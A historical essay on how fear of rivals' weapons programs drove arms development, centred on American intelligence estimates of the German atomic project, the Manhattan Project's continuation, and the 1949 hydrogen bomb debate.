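# Fear of an enemy's weapons program as a driver of arms development

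## Why states must guess at their rivals' weapons programs

States have often built weapons in a hurry because they believed a rival was building the same weapons first. They were sometimes right, but in several of the most expensive cases of the twentieth century the rival's program was small, slow or already abandoned. The United States began its atomic bomb project in response to a German effort that turned out to be minor, and it built missiles in the late 1950s in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. These states were acting on guesses, so the subject belongs to the history of intelligence as much as to the history of weapons.

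The physicist Arthur Compton, who led atomic research at the University of Chicago, made such a guess in a memo of 22 June 1942. He warned Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, that a German atomic bomb was closer than they had supposed a month before. "If the Germans know what we know", Compton wrote, then "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans planned to have any (quoted in Houghton, 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). He asked for secret agents to find the German work and disrupt it.

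Compton's argument used American physics to estimate a date for German bombs, without any agency's report on German bomb work. He did have a rumour from the physicist Leo Szilard, who had written to him on 1 June that the Germans had a nuclear chain reaction going, which would be a first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Szilard had this from a friend, who had it from a son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer, and it was already nine months old. By 15 July Compton was writing to James Conant, another science administrator, of "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had made the reaction work, perhaps two or three months earlier. It is uncertain whether he meant the Dessauer rumour, and the dates fit badly. If he did, he was calling it apparently reliable six weeks after Szilard's letter, with no new evidence.

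The July letter warned of a second weapon, bombs that would scatter radioactive material, which Compton thought the Germans might use "within the next few months". *Fears of a German dirty bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, then secretly placed radiation alarms in Boston, Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Washington and trained a few officers to use them. Germany never got a reactor running during the war, so it could not have made the material. In June 1942, the month of Compton's first memo, the German uranium committee had decided that separating uranium for a bomb was too hard to do in wartime.

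A rival's presumed program is what a state believes the rival is building, as distinct from what the rival is actually building. In the summer of 1942, American scientists estimated that the presumed German program was between six months and three years ahead of their own.

### Looking for a program that may not exist

Analysts can count a rival's tanks and divisions and work out an aircraft's speed and payload by looking at it, but a weapon still in the laboratory gives them very little to count. Houghton treats this as the defining problem of scientific intelligence, a field that grew up around the atomic bomb. Its analysts have to use what they know of a rival's laboratories and people to judge what its scientists might produce some years later. In 1942 hardly anyone could do this, because spies seldom knew enough physics to recognise what mattered and the physicists were amateurs at spying.

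Nor can a state simply ask, since the question gives away its own interest. In the autumn of 1942 two physicists in the United States, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, learned that Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist still in Germany, would lecture in Zurich that December. They thought of sending someone to sound him out, and dropped the idea because any talk of atomic bombs would have told him that the Allies wanted one. (They proposed kidnapping him instead. The military authorities turned that down.)

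Bush had tried a more indirect method that summer. A plant for making bomb material would need a great deal of electricity and cooling water, so he searched data on German infrastructure for a site that used far more power than it should. By late September he had to admit that the search was not working. Germany had power to spare and was importing more from Belgium. It had enlarged many of its power stations, none by enough to suggest a bomb plant, but such a plant could have run off the existing grid. Bush therefore learned almost nothing from the search, because he would probably have found nothing whether or not Germany had a bomb plant.

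Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has a weapons program, then searches for it and finds nothing. If the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting a real program, the probability that one exists falls to about 9 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the probability falls to about 47 percent. The analyst can truthfully report "we looked and saw nothing" after either search, so the report is worth little until someone explains how good the search was.

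Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb in Britain, used a library to get better information than Bush had. In a recording published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he recalls that British intelligence officials asked him early on how to find out what Germany was doing. He sent them a list of people to watch, with Heisenberg at the top. They replied that Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that they had no record of him leaving Britain, although he had left.

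Peierls then decided to gather his own intelligence. A German physics journal printed the lectures at every German university each semester, and he reasoned that nobody could fake the lists because people there would notice if a listed lecturer was missing. Nearly all the German physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different. Heisenberg was missing, and Peierls concluded that he was up to something, but the main impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program". The lack of disruption counted as evidence because a large effort would have had to pull those men away from teaching.

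Silence about research can also mislead a careful reader. A comment beneath Wellerstein's article quotes Harris and Paxman's book *A Higher Form of Killing* (1982) on German scientists who noticed that American journals had stopped mentioning compounds related to nerve gas. They correctly inferred censorship but thought the censors were hiding an American nerve gas, when the secret was the insecticide DDT.

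According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held that without "positive knowledge to the contrary", the Americans had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of government and industry. That standard is very hard to meet from outside. *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, says that Allied planners could confirm how little the Germans had only through ALSOS, an intelligence mission that entered Europe with the invading armies. In peacetime a state can't inspect a rival's laboratories without permission, so it can go on presuming for years that a weapons program exists because it has no evidence to the contrary.

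### How estimates fill the gap

After six months of trying to find evidence, Bush (1942) told the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that "almost no real information is available" and that comparisons with Germany were close to pure speculation. He made a comparison anyway, as he more or less had to. People who have no information form estimates in fairly regular ways, most of which have names.

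A rival's capability is what it could build, and its intention is what it has decided to build. The Americans knew that Germany held uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and had captured a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a substance useful in reactors. This was evidence of capability. Bush's best evidence of intention was that the plant had raised its output and was shipping it to Germany, which was as consistent with an atomic power project as with a bomb. Analysts often treat evidence of capability as proof of intention, mainly because it is the evidence they have.

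Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival reasons and chooses as one's own side does. In June 1942, the chemist Harold Urey estimated that an American plant for separating uranium would take two years. He believed Germany had started a year before the United States, so he concluded that a German plant should be running in one year. Apart from the head start, he based this estimate on the American timeline. In 1941, Compton suggested radioactive weapons for American use, and a year later he warned of German ones. Wellerstein remarks that people who study radioactive hazards intently see every threat as a radioactive hazard.

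Judging a rival's progress by one's own can produce opposite conclusions within months. Houghton argues that American alarm rose sharply in the first half of 1942 because American results had begun to make a bomb look feasible, which implied that the Germans could build one too. By December, Bush reported that a German bomb in 1943 was highly improbable, based on the Americans' own timetable and difficulties. The Americans had learned little about Germany in between, but their scientists had found that a bomb would need 15 to 25 kilograms of material instead of the 5 to 10 they had expected. Their own target date had slipped towards 1945, and the presumed German date slipped with it.

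Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will reason as you do, is sometimes accurate. Physics is the same in both countries, and German scientists knew, as the Americans assumed, that fission might yield a bomb. But the Americans also assumed that Germany would choose to build one, whereas Hitler's government concluded that atomic weapons would come too late for the war and put its money into rockets.

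Groves's rule is a worst-case assumption: it means planning as if the most dangerous reading of unclear evidence were true. There is a respectable argument for this. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter on the CIA's Cold War analysis, Garthoff explains that estimators leaned towards the worst threat they found plausible because an underestimate could end in disaster, while an overestimate meant only some excess insurance. Put crudely, if losing an arms race would be a thousand times as bad as taking part in one, even a one-in-500 chance that the rival is racing seems reason enough to join.

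Building extra weapons as a precaution can increase the danger it was meant to reduce, because a rival may see the weapons and respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make another less safe. A wartime American subcommittee came close to providing an example. Worried about German radioactive weapons, it recommended that studies of American ones begin at once if the military wanted to be ready to reply. If the Germans had heard of such studies, they would have had the same reason for alarm.

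In his December report, Bush asked for a crash program, a development effort given top priority and money so that it finishes years earlier than normal. He requested the highest priority for materials and staff, estimated the total cost at about $400 million, and proposed pursuing three methods of making bomb material at once because dropping any of them did not yet seem safe.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, by mistake or on purpose. The best-known modern example is the American case about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. People can inflate a threat without lying, and Compton seems to have believed what he wrote in 1942. But he also led a laboratory that stood to grow if Washington took the German threat seriously, so he had little reason to look for the flaw in his argument.

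Since 1950, the US government has regularly made such guesses in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question, such as how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union will have in three years, and it records dissents. The CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* reprints many of the declassified estimates on Soviet strategic forces. Historians can therefore compare a dated prediction with what the Soviet Union went on to build, which they can rarely do for the fears of 1942.

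### Judging a guess afterwards

Four questions do most of the work in any of these cases:

1. What did the state believe, and on what evidence?
2. What was the rival doing at the time?
3. When did the truth come out, and who learned it?
4. What then happened to the program that the fear had started?

Dates matter because a fear that was reasonable when a program began may no longer be justified midway through. It also matters who knew, since analysts may learn the truth long before the president, the legislature or the scientists working on the program. If a program continues unchanged after news that the rival is not racing, something other than fear must by then be sustaining it.

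The original error was still understandable. In his chapter on 1942, "A Reasonable Fear", Houghton makes a good case that the fear was justified, and an official who ignored the evidence would have been reckless. German chemists had discovered fission. In June 1939 a German physicist had published an article on exploiting nuclear energy in a journal available in Britain and the United States. Peter Debye, who had directed Berlin's leading physics institute, arrived in America in 1940 and reported that the Germans had forced him out and that practically everyone in Germany who knew atomic physics was going in and out of the institute. Heisenberg had turned down job offers in the United States in the summer of 1939 and gone home.

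A single bad outcome is poor evidence of bad judgment. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and the usual way to tell which is to check many such judgments together.

A few famous false alarms do not show how often such alarms are false, because some are famous for the size of what states built in response. In a broader count, a researcher writing for Good Authority, a political science site, finds that since the 1960s intelligence agencies have underestimated a country's nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it, with Iraq in 2003 as a major exception. The count concerns how far along countries were, which is not quite the same as whether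 they were racing anyone. Still, it is a reason not to assume Compton's memo is typical.

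## The American atomic bomb and the German project, 1939–1945

The German atomic project that alarmed American scientists in 1939 was real. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In April 1939 the German education ministry started a uranium research program and banned uranium exports. The same month the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive that, as quoted by OSTI, would give "that country which first makes use of it an unsurpassable advantage".

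Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that physicists might soon set up a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, which could lead to extremely powerful bombs. He ended with a few lines of evidence about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German foreign ministry official was attached to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American work on uranium.

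Both points were accurate. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* that Einstein was in effect urging the United States to start the second atomic project, since Germany had started the first in April. At this stage the presumed German program matched the actual one fairly well. The two diverged later, when Germany kept to research and the Americans went on presuming that it was working toward a bomb.

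### From the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the production decision

In 1939 few physicists had a clear idea of how a uranium bomb would work. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variety of the element) that splits most readily, and slow neutrons split it far more readily than fast ones. Most physicists therefore assumed that a bomb would need a moderator, a substance such as water or graphite that slows neutrons. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought the reaction in such a bomb would stop at a few thousand degrees, because the moderator would be too hot to slow neutrons.

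In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, described a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 with no moderator, in which fast neutrons would carry the reaction. Their memorandum apparently took them a few days. They estimated that about a kilogram would be enough, which was much too low. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts American output of enriched uranium by mid-August 1945 at about 70 kilograms, enough for one bomb. The underestimate made a bomb look easier to build than it was, for Germany as well as for Britain.

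Frisch and Peierls also argued that no shelter would protect a city, so if Germany had the bomb or was going to have it, the best reply would be a threat to retaliate with a similar bomb. The British government set up a scientific committee, known as MAUD, to examine their physics, and in the summer of 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible.

The Americans were slower. Their scientists had access to the MAUD meetings, yet in May 1941 Compton's committee on fission was still writing about bombs that used slow neutrons. Its second report, in July, added fast neutrons and a second possible bomb material, plutonium. A nuclear reactor (then called a "pile") turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists can extract without the enormous labour of separating isotopes. Glenn Seaborg's group in California had shown that spring that plutonium splits even more readily than uranium-235.

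Roosevelt approved an atomic program on 9 October 1941. In the summer of 1942, while Compton was warning Bush that German bombs might fall within a year, the Americans moved from research to production. The army formally established the Manhattan Project that August. Park and colleagues note that from 1939 to 1942 the Americans mostly described their work as catching up with a German lead.

### The German decision of 1942

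Germany did have a head start. The army took control of nuclear research when war broke out in September 1939, nearly three years before the American army did the same. The conquests of 1940 then brought it Belgian uranium, the Norwegian heavy water plant and an unfinished cyclotron in Paris. (A cyclotron accelerates particles, and before reactors existed it was the only way to make plutonium in any appreciable amount.)

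The two countries stayed roughly level in reactor research until mid-1942. That year, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Enrico Fermi's in Chicago each built a pile that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, though neither could sustain a reaction. Fermi's pile was already much larger. The Leipzig pile held about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, while Fermi's held 32,000 kilograms of graphite. By December, when he achieved the first self-sustaining reaction, he had more than ten times as much graphite.

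Germany decided in 1942 not to pursue a bomb. In December 1941, with the campaign in Russia going badly, the German leadership had ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army Ordnance Office reviewed its uranium work in February 1942 and handed it back to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June, Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. According to the Nuclear Museum, Heisenberg caused a small sensation by using the word "bomb", since many of the scientists and officials present had not known that one was possible. Speer thought afterward that a bomb would need at least two years of preparation, even with full support, and that the physicists themselves did not want to put much into it. The government continued the reactor work on a modest scale and ordered no bombs.

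Speer's reasons were practical. A bomb would come too late and would take labour and raw materials that the armed forces needed at once. Speer later said that Heisenberg also could not promise him that a chain reaction, once started, would stop. The money went to the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks. Popp and colleagues put the wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, one two-hundredth as much.

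The Germans also concluded that nobody else was likely to succeed, because they judged the Americans by their own difficulties. The same kind of mirror-imaging frightened Compton, but it reassured the Germans. German intelligence seems to have been unaware that the Manhattan Project was interviewing hundreds of thousands of people for jobs. When Heisenberg heard the news of Hiroshima, he said he did not believe a word of it.

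#### Whether a German bomb program ever started

Popp and colleagues argue that the German bomb program, whose failure historians have long tried to explain, never started. Their main evidence is the German army's report of February 1942. Its introduction and conclusion describe "element 94" (plutonium) as a promising explosive. But the technical part, more than a hundred pages based on 140 secret reports, contains no work on plutonium or on the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works. After the war, the British secretly recorded ten German scientists interned at Farm Hall, a country house in England. The transcripts show that Heisenberg had never calculated how much uranium a bomb would need.

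On this account, Germany had no equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so its officials had no basis for deciding to spend billions. It also lacked a patron after April 1940, when Karl Becker, the trained chemist who ran the Army Ordnance Office, killed himself after other officers blamed him for ammunition shortages. His successor had no ties to science. In June 1940 an American paper showed German physicists the route to plutonium, but Germany had just beaten France and seemed to need no new weapon.

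Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, grants that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort to build a bomb. But he holds that the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had, and that whether they "tried" depends on what one means by trying. Popp and colleagues object that scientists who were trying would at least have worked out the physics of the weapon. I suspect many readers will agree with Popp and colleagues, but the dispute hardly matters to the history of American fear.

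Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb, because the American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and a German copy would have been an easy target for bombers. They think Germany would have had a slim chance of building a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940.

Park and colleagues are more pessimistic. They measured surviving uranium cubes from Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, the B8 pile of April 1945, and simulated the pile. Each generation of neutrons was only 0.94 times as large as the one before, and a working reactor needs a ratio of at least 1. According to the simulation, Heisenberg needed about twice the uranium and more than twice the heavy water, more of each than Germany had, though he claimed in 1947 that a little more uranium would probably have been enough. The two findings are compatible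 because Popp and colleagues consider a hypothetical Germany that greatly expanded production from 1940, while Park and colleagues consider what it actually produced.

Park and colleagues also find that German graphite was unsuitable as a moderator. Its makers used coke from coal, which contained too much neutron-absorbing boron, while the Americans had found an unusually clean petroleum coke. OSTI's history gives the familiar account that a critical error by the physicist Walther Bothe in 1941 led Germany to reject graphite and depend on scarce heavy water. But Bothe's measurement was sound, so a better experiment would not have given Germany a reactor.

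### What the Allies learned, and when

The Allies took almost three years to become sure of what Germany had decided by June 1942, though some were sure much earlier than others.

The first reassuring signs came from German physics journals. In August 1942, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist in Britain, surveyed about six months of these journals and found mostly matters of minor importance. During the war, German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by the people a bomb program would have needed. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied these papers systematically.

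Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, examined one such paper by two of Heisenberg's co-workers. They had written it as a secret report in January 1942, and a German journal printed it in 1944, apparently unchanged. On 4 March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote about what it might mean to Robert Furman, who handled foreign intelligence for Groves. Taken at face value, open publication suggested that the Germans were very far behind, but Oppenheimer cautioned that they might be feigning ignorance. An analyst who allows for deception can discount almost any reassuring evidence, but his caution was reasonable because the Americans were hiding their own work.

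British intelligence had better sources than journals. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist at the scientific publisher Springer, spied for Britain inside Germany. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. They could follow Heisenberg's movements all too easily, and they saw no sign of the industrial construction that a wartime bomb would require. This search was much better than Bush's 1942 search of electricity data, so its failure to find anything was stronger evidence.

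The British passed their conclusion to the Americans. On 17 January 1944 Groves replied to Field Marshal John Dill that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but that while doubts remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Before accepting it, he wanted someone to explain away the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material and the early interest of its scientists. Both were true, and would have been true whether or not Germany was building a bomb, so the British could hardly explain them away.

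Secretary of War Henry Stimson changed his account in the spring of 1944. In February he told a few congressional leaders that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". On 10 June he told some of the same men that early in the effort the Americans "had been in a serious race with Germany", and had probably started behind. Bush added that after the heavy bombing of German industry the Americans were probably well ahead. The change of tense shouldn't be given too much weight, since it comes from meeting notes, but Stimson was now using the German threat to justify money already spent.

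The Alsos mission settled the question of whether Germany was close to having an atomic bomb. Boris Pash, an army officer, led the mission, and the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific head. Its members seized papers, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity, which a large reactor might have released. In late November 1944, after finding papers at the University of Strasbourg, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

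Even Goudsmit was not certain that the evidence justified this. The following month an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. He carried a gun in case the Germans had found some easier method by chance, but he judged that Heisenberg was not building a bomb. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until April 1945, when Alsos captured most of the German uranium. Germany surrendered in May.

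The evidence accumulated for about sixteen months between the British conclusion and the capture of the uranium. In January 1944 Groves could defend his caution. As an illustration with invented numbers, if he began with a 50 percent chance that Germany had an industrial program, and British intelligence had an 80 percent chance of detecting one but found nothing, a 17 percent chance would remain. Few wartime commanders would have ignored that. If the search at Strasbourg then had a 90 percent chance of finding traces of such a program and found none, the probability would fall to about 2 percent. Germany would also have had to finish its bomb before losing the war.

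### Why the work went on

The Americans began to think about Japan as a target before they knew how far the German bomb project had progressed. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the American project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In June Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the program would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

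He had good reason to raise it. A bomb meant to deter Germany had to be ready by the time Germany had one, but it might never be used. Japan had no bomb to deter, so the American bomb could only be a weapon to use against it. Japanese experts concluded in early 1943 that building a bomb might take them ten years or more, and the Allies suspected that Japanese research had not got far.

The plants were only partly finished when the doubts about Germany began. At the end of 1943 the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge had only just started its first production unit, which worked very badly. The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, around the time Stimson began to speak of the race in the past tense. The first reactor at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, began running in late September. Goudsmit reached his conclusion two months later, before the other two Hanford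 reactors had started and before any gas had entered the huge gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge.

The project cost about $2 billion, five times the figure Bush had given in December 1942. About $1.2 billion went to Oak Ridge, $390 million to Hanford and $74 million to Los Alamos. By one estimate, about one in 250 Americans had worked on the project by August 1945. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project was too expensive and complex for stopping to be considered. Politicians also worried about having nothing to show for the money. James Byrnes, who ran the war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed.

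#### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because the German threat had gone. He had joined for the reason that Frisch and Peierls gave. He wrote that the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one and threaten to retaliate, and that he never imagined using it, even against Germany (reproduced in the blog post *leaving manhatten project*, 2005).

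*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, describes how this reason fell away. In March 1944, over dinner at the house of James Chadwick, who led the British team, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. If Rotblat reported the remark correctly, Groves made it about two months after telling Dill that he could not yet rule out a German bomb. Groves could have held both views, but subduing the Soviets would have remained a purpose whatever he learned about the German project.

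Rotblat also inferred from how long the Americans were taking that the Germans would not build a bomb first. In 1942 Compton had likewise judged German progress from American progress, and the result had frightened him. Towards the end of 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up. In his words, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to leave.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file of accusations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could disprove much of it, because agents had given dates for conversations that never took place, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. But he insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat's official reason was worry about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

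Rotblat certainly left the Manhattan Project in December 1944, but it is uncertain how far to trust his account. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his own papers are inconsistent with some aspects of it. He was writing some forty years later, after a career of campaigning against nuclear weapons, and people in that position tend to remember their motives as simpler than they were. The remark by Groves calls for the most caution, since Rotblat admitted that he could not vouch for the exact words.

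The silence imposed on Rotblat may have mattered more than his departure, because it kept his colleagues from hearing his argument. But they knew how slowly their own work was going, and by the end of 1944 even ordinary scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target.

In conversations before and long after he left, Rotblat heard several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity. These scientists wanted the test to show whether their calculations were right, and would join a debate about using the bomb afterwards. Some believed that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought all of these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat was the one man who left,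 so his judgment may be a little hard on those who stayed. The argument about American lives, at least, was serious, since the war in the Pacific was still going on.

#### The Franck report and the Szilard petition

The strongest organised objections came from Compton's laboratory in Chicago, where the scientists had largely finished their work and had time to think about what would follow. In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard and Seaborg, sent the Franck report to Washington. They expected other countries to build bombs within a few years whatever the United States did. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement on international control and set off an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

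That same month, a panel of four scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Compton, reported that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Germany was no longer part of either side's argument.

Szilard tried again in July with a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists at Chicago signed. They wrote that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, to which the only defence might be a counterattack, but that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to weigh the moral responsibility himself. The petition went up through the project's chain of command, and there is no sign that Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

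*The early days of Pugwash*, in Physics Today, recounts that after these appeals went unheeded and the United States dropped the bombs, many scientists formed groups that became the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of nuclear energy.

Szilard had helped start the project and later tried to stop the bomb's use, but his aim had changed less than the project's. He had wanted a bomb to protect against a German one, and he had been uneasy throughout. When Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, Szilard shook his hand and told him the day would go down as a black one in the history of mankind.

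### Whether the project was a mistake

Critics argue that the Manhattan Project answered a threat that did not exist and produced a dangerous weapon sooner than necessary. Neither Germany nor Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious bomb program during the war, so the American bomb deterred nobody from using one. The United States would not have made such an effort without leading scientists pressing for it and joining it, and they did so because they feared a German bomb. At its peak the project cost about 0.4 percent of annual national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. On this reasoning, the fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

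The critics add that the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control the bomb if it had been built after Stalin's death in March 1953 and had not been used on a city.

Nobody could know at the time how the German project would turn out. The scientists feared that a murderous regime, already in control of much of Europe, would get the bomb first and use it to keep Europe or take more. Preventing that seemed worth a great deal of money, even if the chance of it was small. Even Popp and colleagues allow that an all-out effort begun in 1940 might have produced a few bombs. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt a great mistake, but said the danger of a German bomb was some justification. Rotblat, who had more right than most to condemn the project, wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

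Many critics accept this for the years up to 1942. Their complaint is that the project did not stop when better evidence arrived.

The estimate that the bomb would have come a decade later without the war is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that no government would have paid for a bomb until the mid-1950s. But enough of the physics was already public for scientists in several countries to see that a bomb might be possible, and the United States spent heavily on weapons in peacetime once it saw the Soviet Union as a rival. Few governments would have built three kinds of enrichment plant at once for a weapon nobody was sure would work, so a delay of some years seems likely, though the number of years is a guess.

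The 1942 decision to begin production did the most to hasten the bomb, and it was made when fear of a German bomb was most reasonable. Stopping in December 1944 would not have delayed nuclear weapons by anything like a decade, because the Americans had already built most of the plants and solved much of the physics. It could have changed how the world first encountered the bomb, which Franck and Szilard were trying to influence.

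The small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb can justify starting the project and probably continuing it through most of 1944, but not anything done after Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the first test. Those who defend the project's last months have to argue that the war with Japan or the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union was itself a good reason to continue.

Better intelligence would have been most useful in the summer of 1942. Speer heard Heisenberg's briefing in June, and the U.S. Army established the Manhattan Project in August. If a reliable source in Berlin had reported between those dates that Germany had decided not to pursue a bomb, Roosevelt might still have gone ahead, since the report would have come from only one man and Germany could have changed its mind. But he could have chosen a slower and cheaper program. Instead, the United States committed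 itself to the most expensive version of the project within weeks of the German decision.

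## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

The Manhattan Project left behind an idea for a much larger bomb. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together as they do in the sun, while a fission bomb splits heavy nuclei. Fusion needs temperatures of many millions of degrees, which physicists hoped to reach by exploding a fission bomb. The fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that was fairly cheap. Adding more deuterium would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. The physicists called the weapon the Super and expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

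American interest in a hydrogen bomb came before any fear of a Soviet one. The physicist Edward Teller discussed the idea over lunch with Enrico Fermi in early 1942 and pursued it for the next ten years. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds that Los Alamos gave it a low priority during the war because the theory had run into trouble and the fission bomb came first. But none of the scientists there objected to studying it. In May 1945 James Byrnes told a government committee on atomic policy that the United States should push forward with nuclear research to be sure of staying ahead, and those present generally agreed.

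In 1949 nobody had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Teller had told a 1946 conference at Los Alamos that one could probably be ready within two years, but most of his audience found this incredible, according to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*. Physicists could not test the idea on a small scale in a laboratory, and most of those at Los Alamos spent the late 1940s improving fission bombs.

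The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, on the scale of the Manhattan Project if necessary. "That is the way to stay ahead", he wrote. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, quotes the memo in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

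### The General Advisory Committee's report

The AEC referred the proposal to its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer whose technical advice it nearly always took. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October; Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that no member would endorse developing the Super with high priority, and that all eight thought it would be wrong at that moment to commit the country to an all-out effort.

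The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Its members objected mainly to the bomb's use, since a weapon that destroyed hundreds of square miles would also kill the people living there. They wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They were also unsure whether it would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs.

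In the same report, the committee asked for more of nearly everything else. It wanted to expand production of bomb material, adapt fission bombs for battlefield use, and continue work on a "booster," which would use a little fusion to make fission bombs more efficient.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex stating that it "should never be produced" and might become "a weapon of genocide". They wanted an unqualified American commitment not to build it, which they hoped would set an example. They thought it far from certain that the Soviets would produce a Super within a decade. If the Soviets did build and use one, they believed, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect from its large stock of atomic bombs.

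Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex, in which they called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their language was stronger than the majority's, but their proposal was more conditional. They proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test a Super before it could rely on one, and other countries would very probably detect the test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

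The argument about retaliation has held up better than the argument about example. Under the first argument, the United States would not need a Super of its own even if the Soviets built one, because fission bombs could already destroy Moscow and a bigger bomb would add little to the threat. There was much less reason to hope that Stalin would follow an American example. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to both Conant and Oppenheimer and could not understand why they believed Stalin would. Bundy, who became a friend of Oppenheimer's, finds that neither man ever gave solid reasons.

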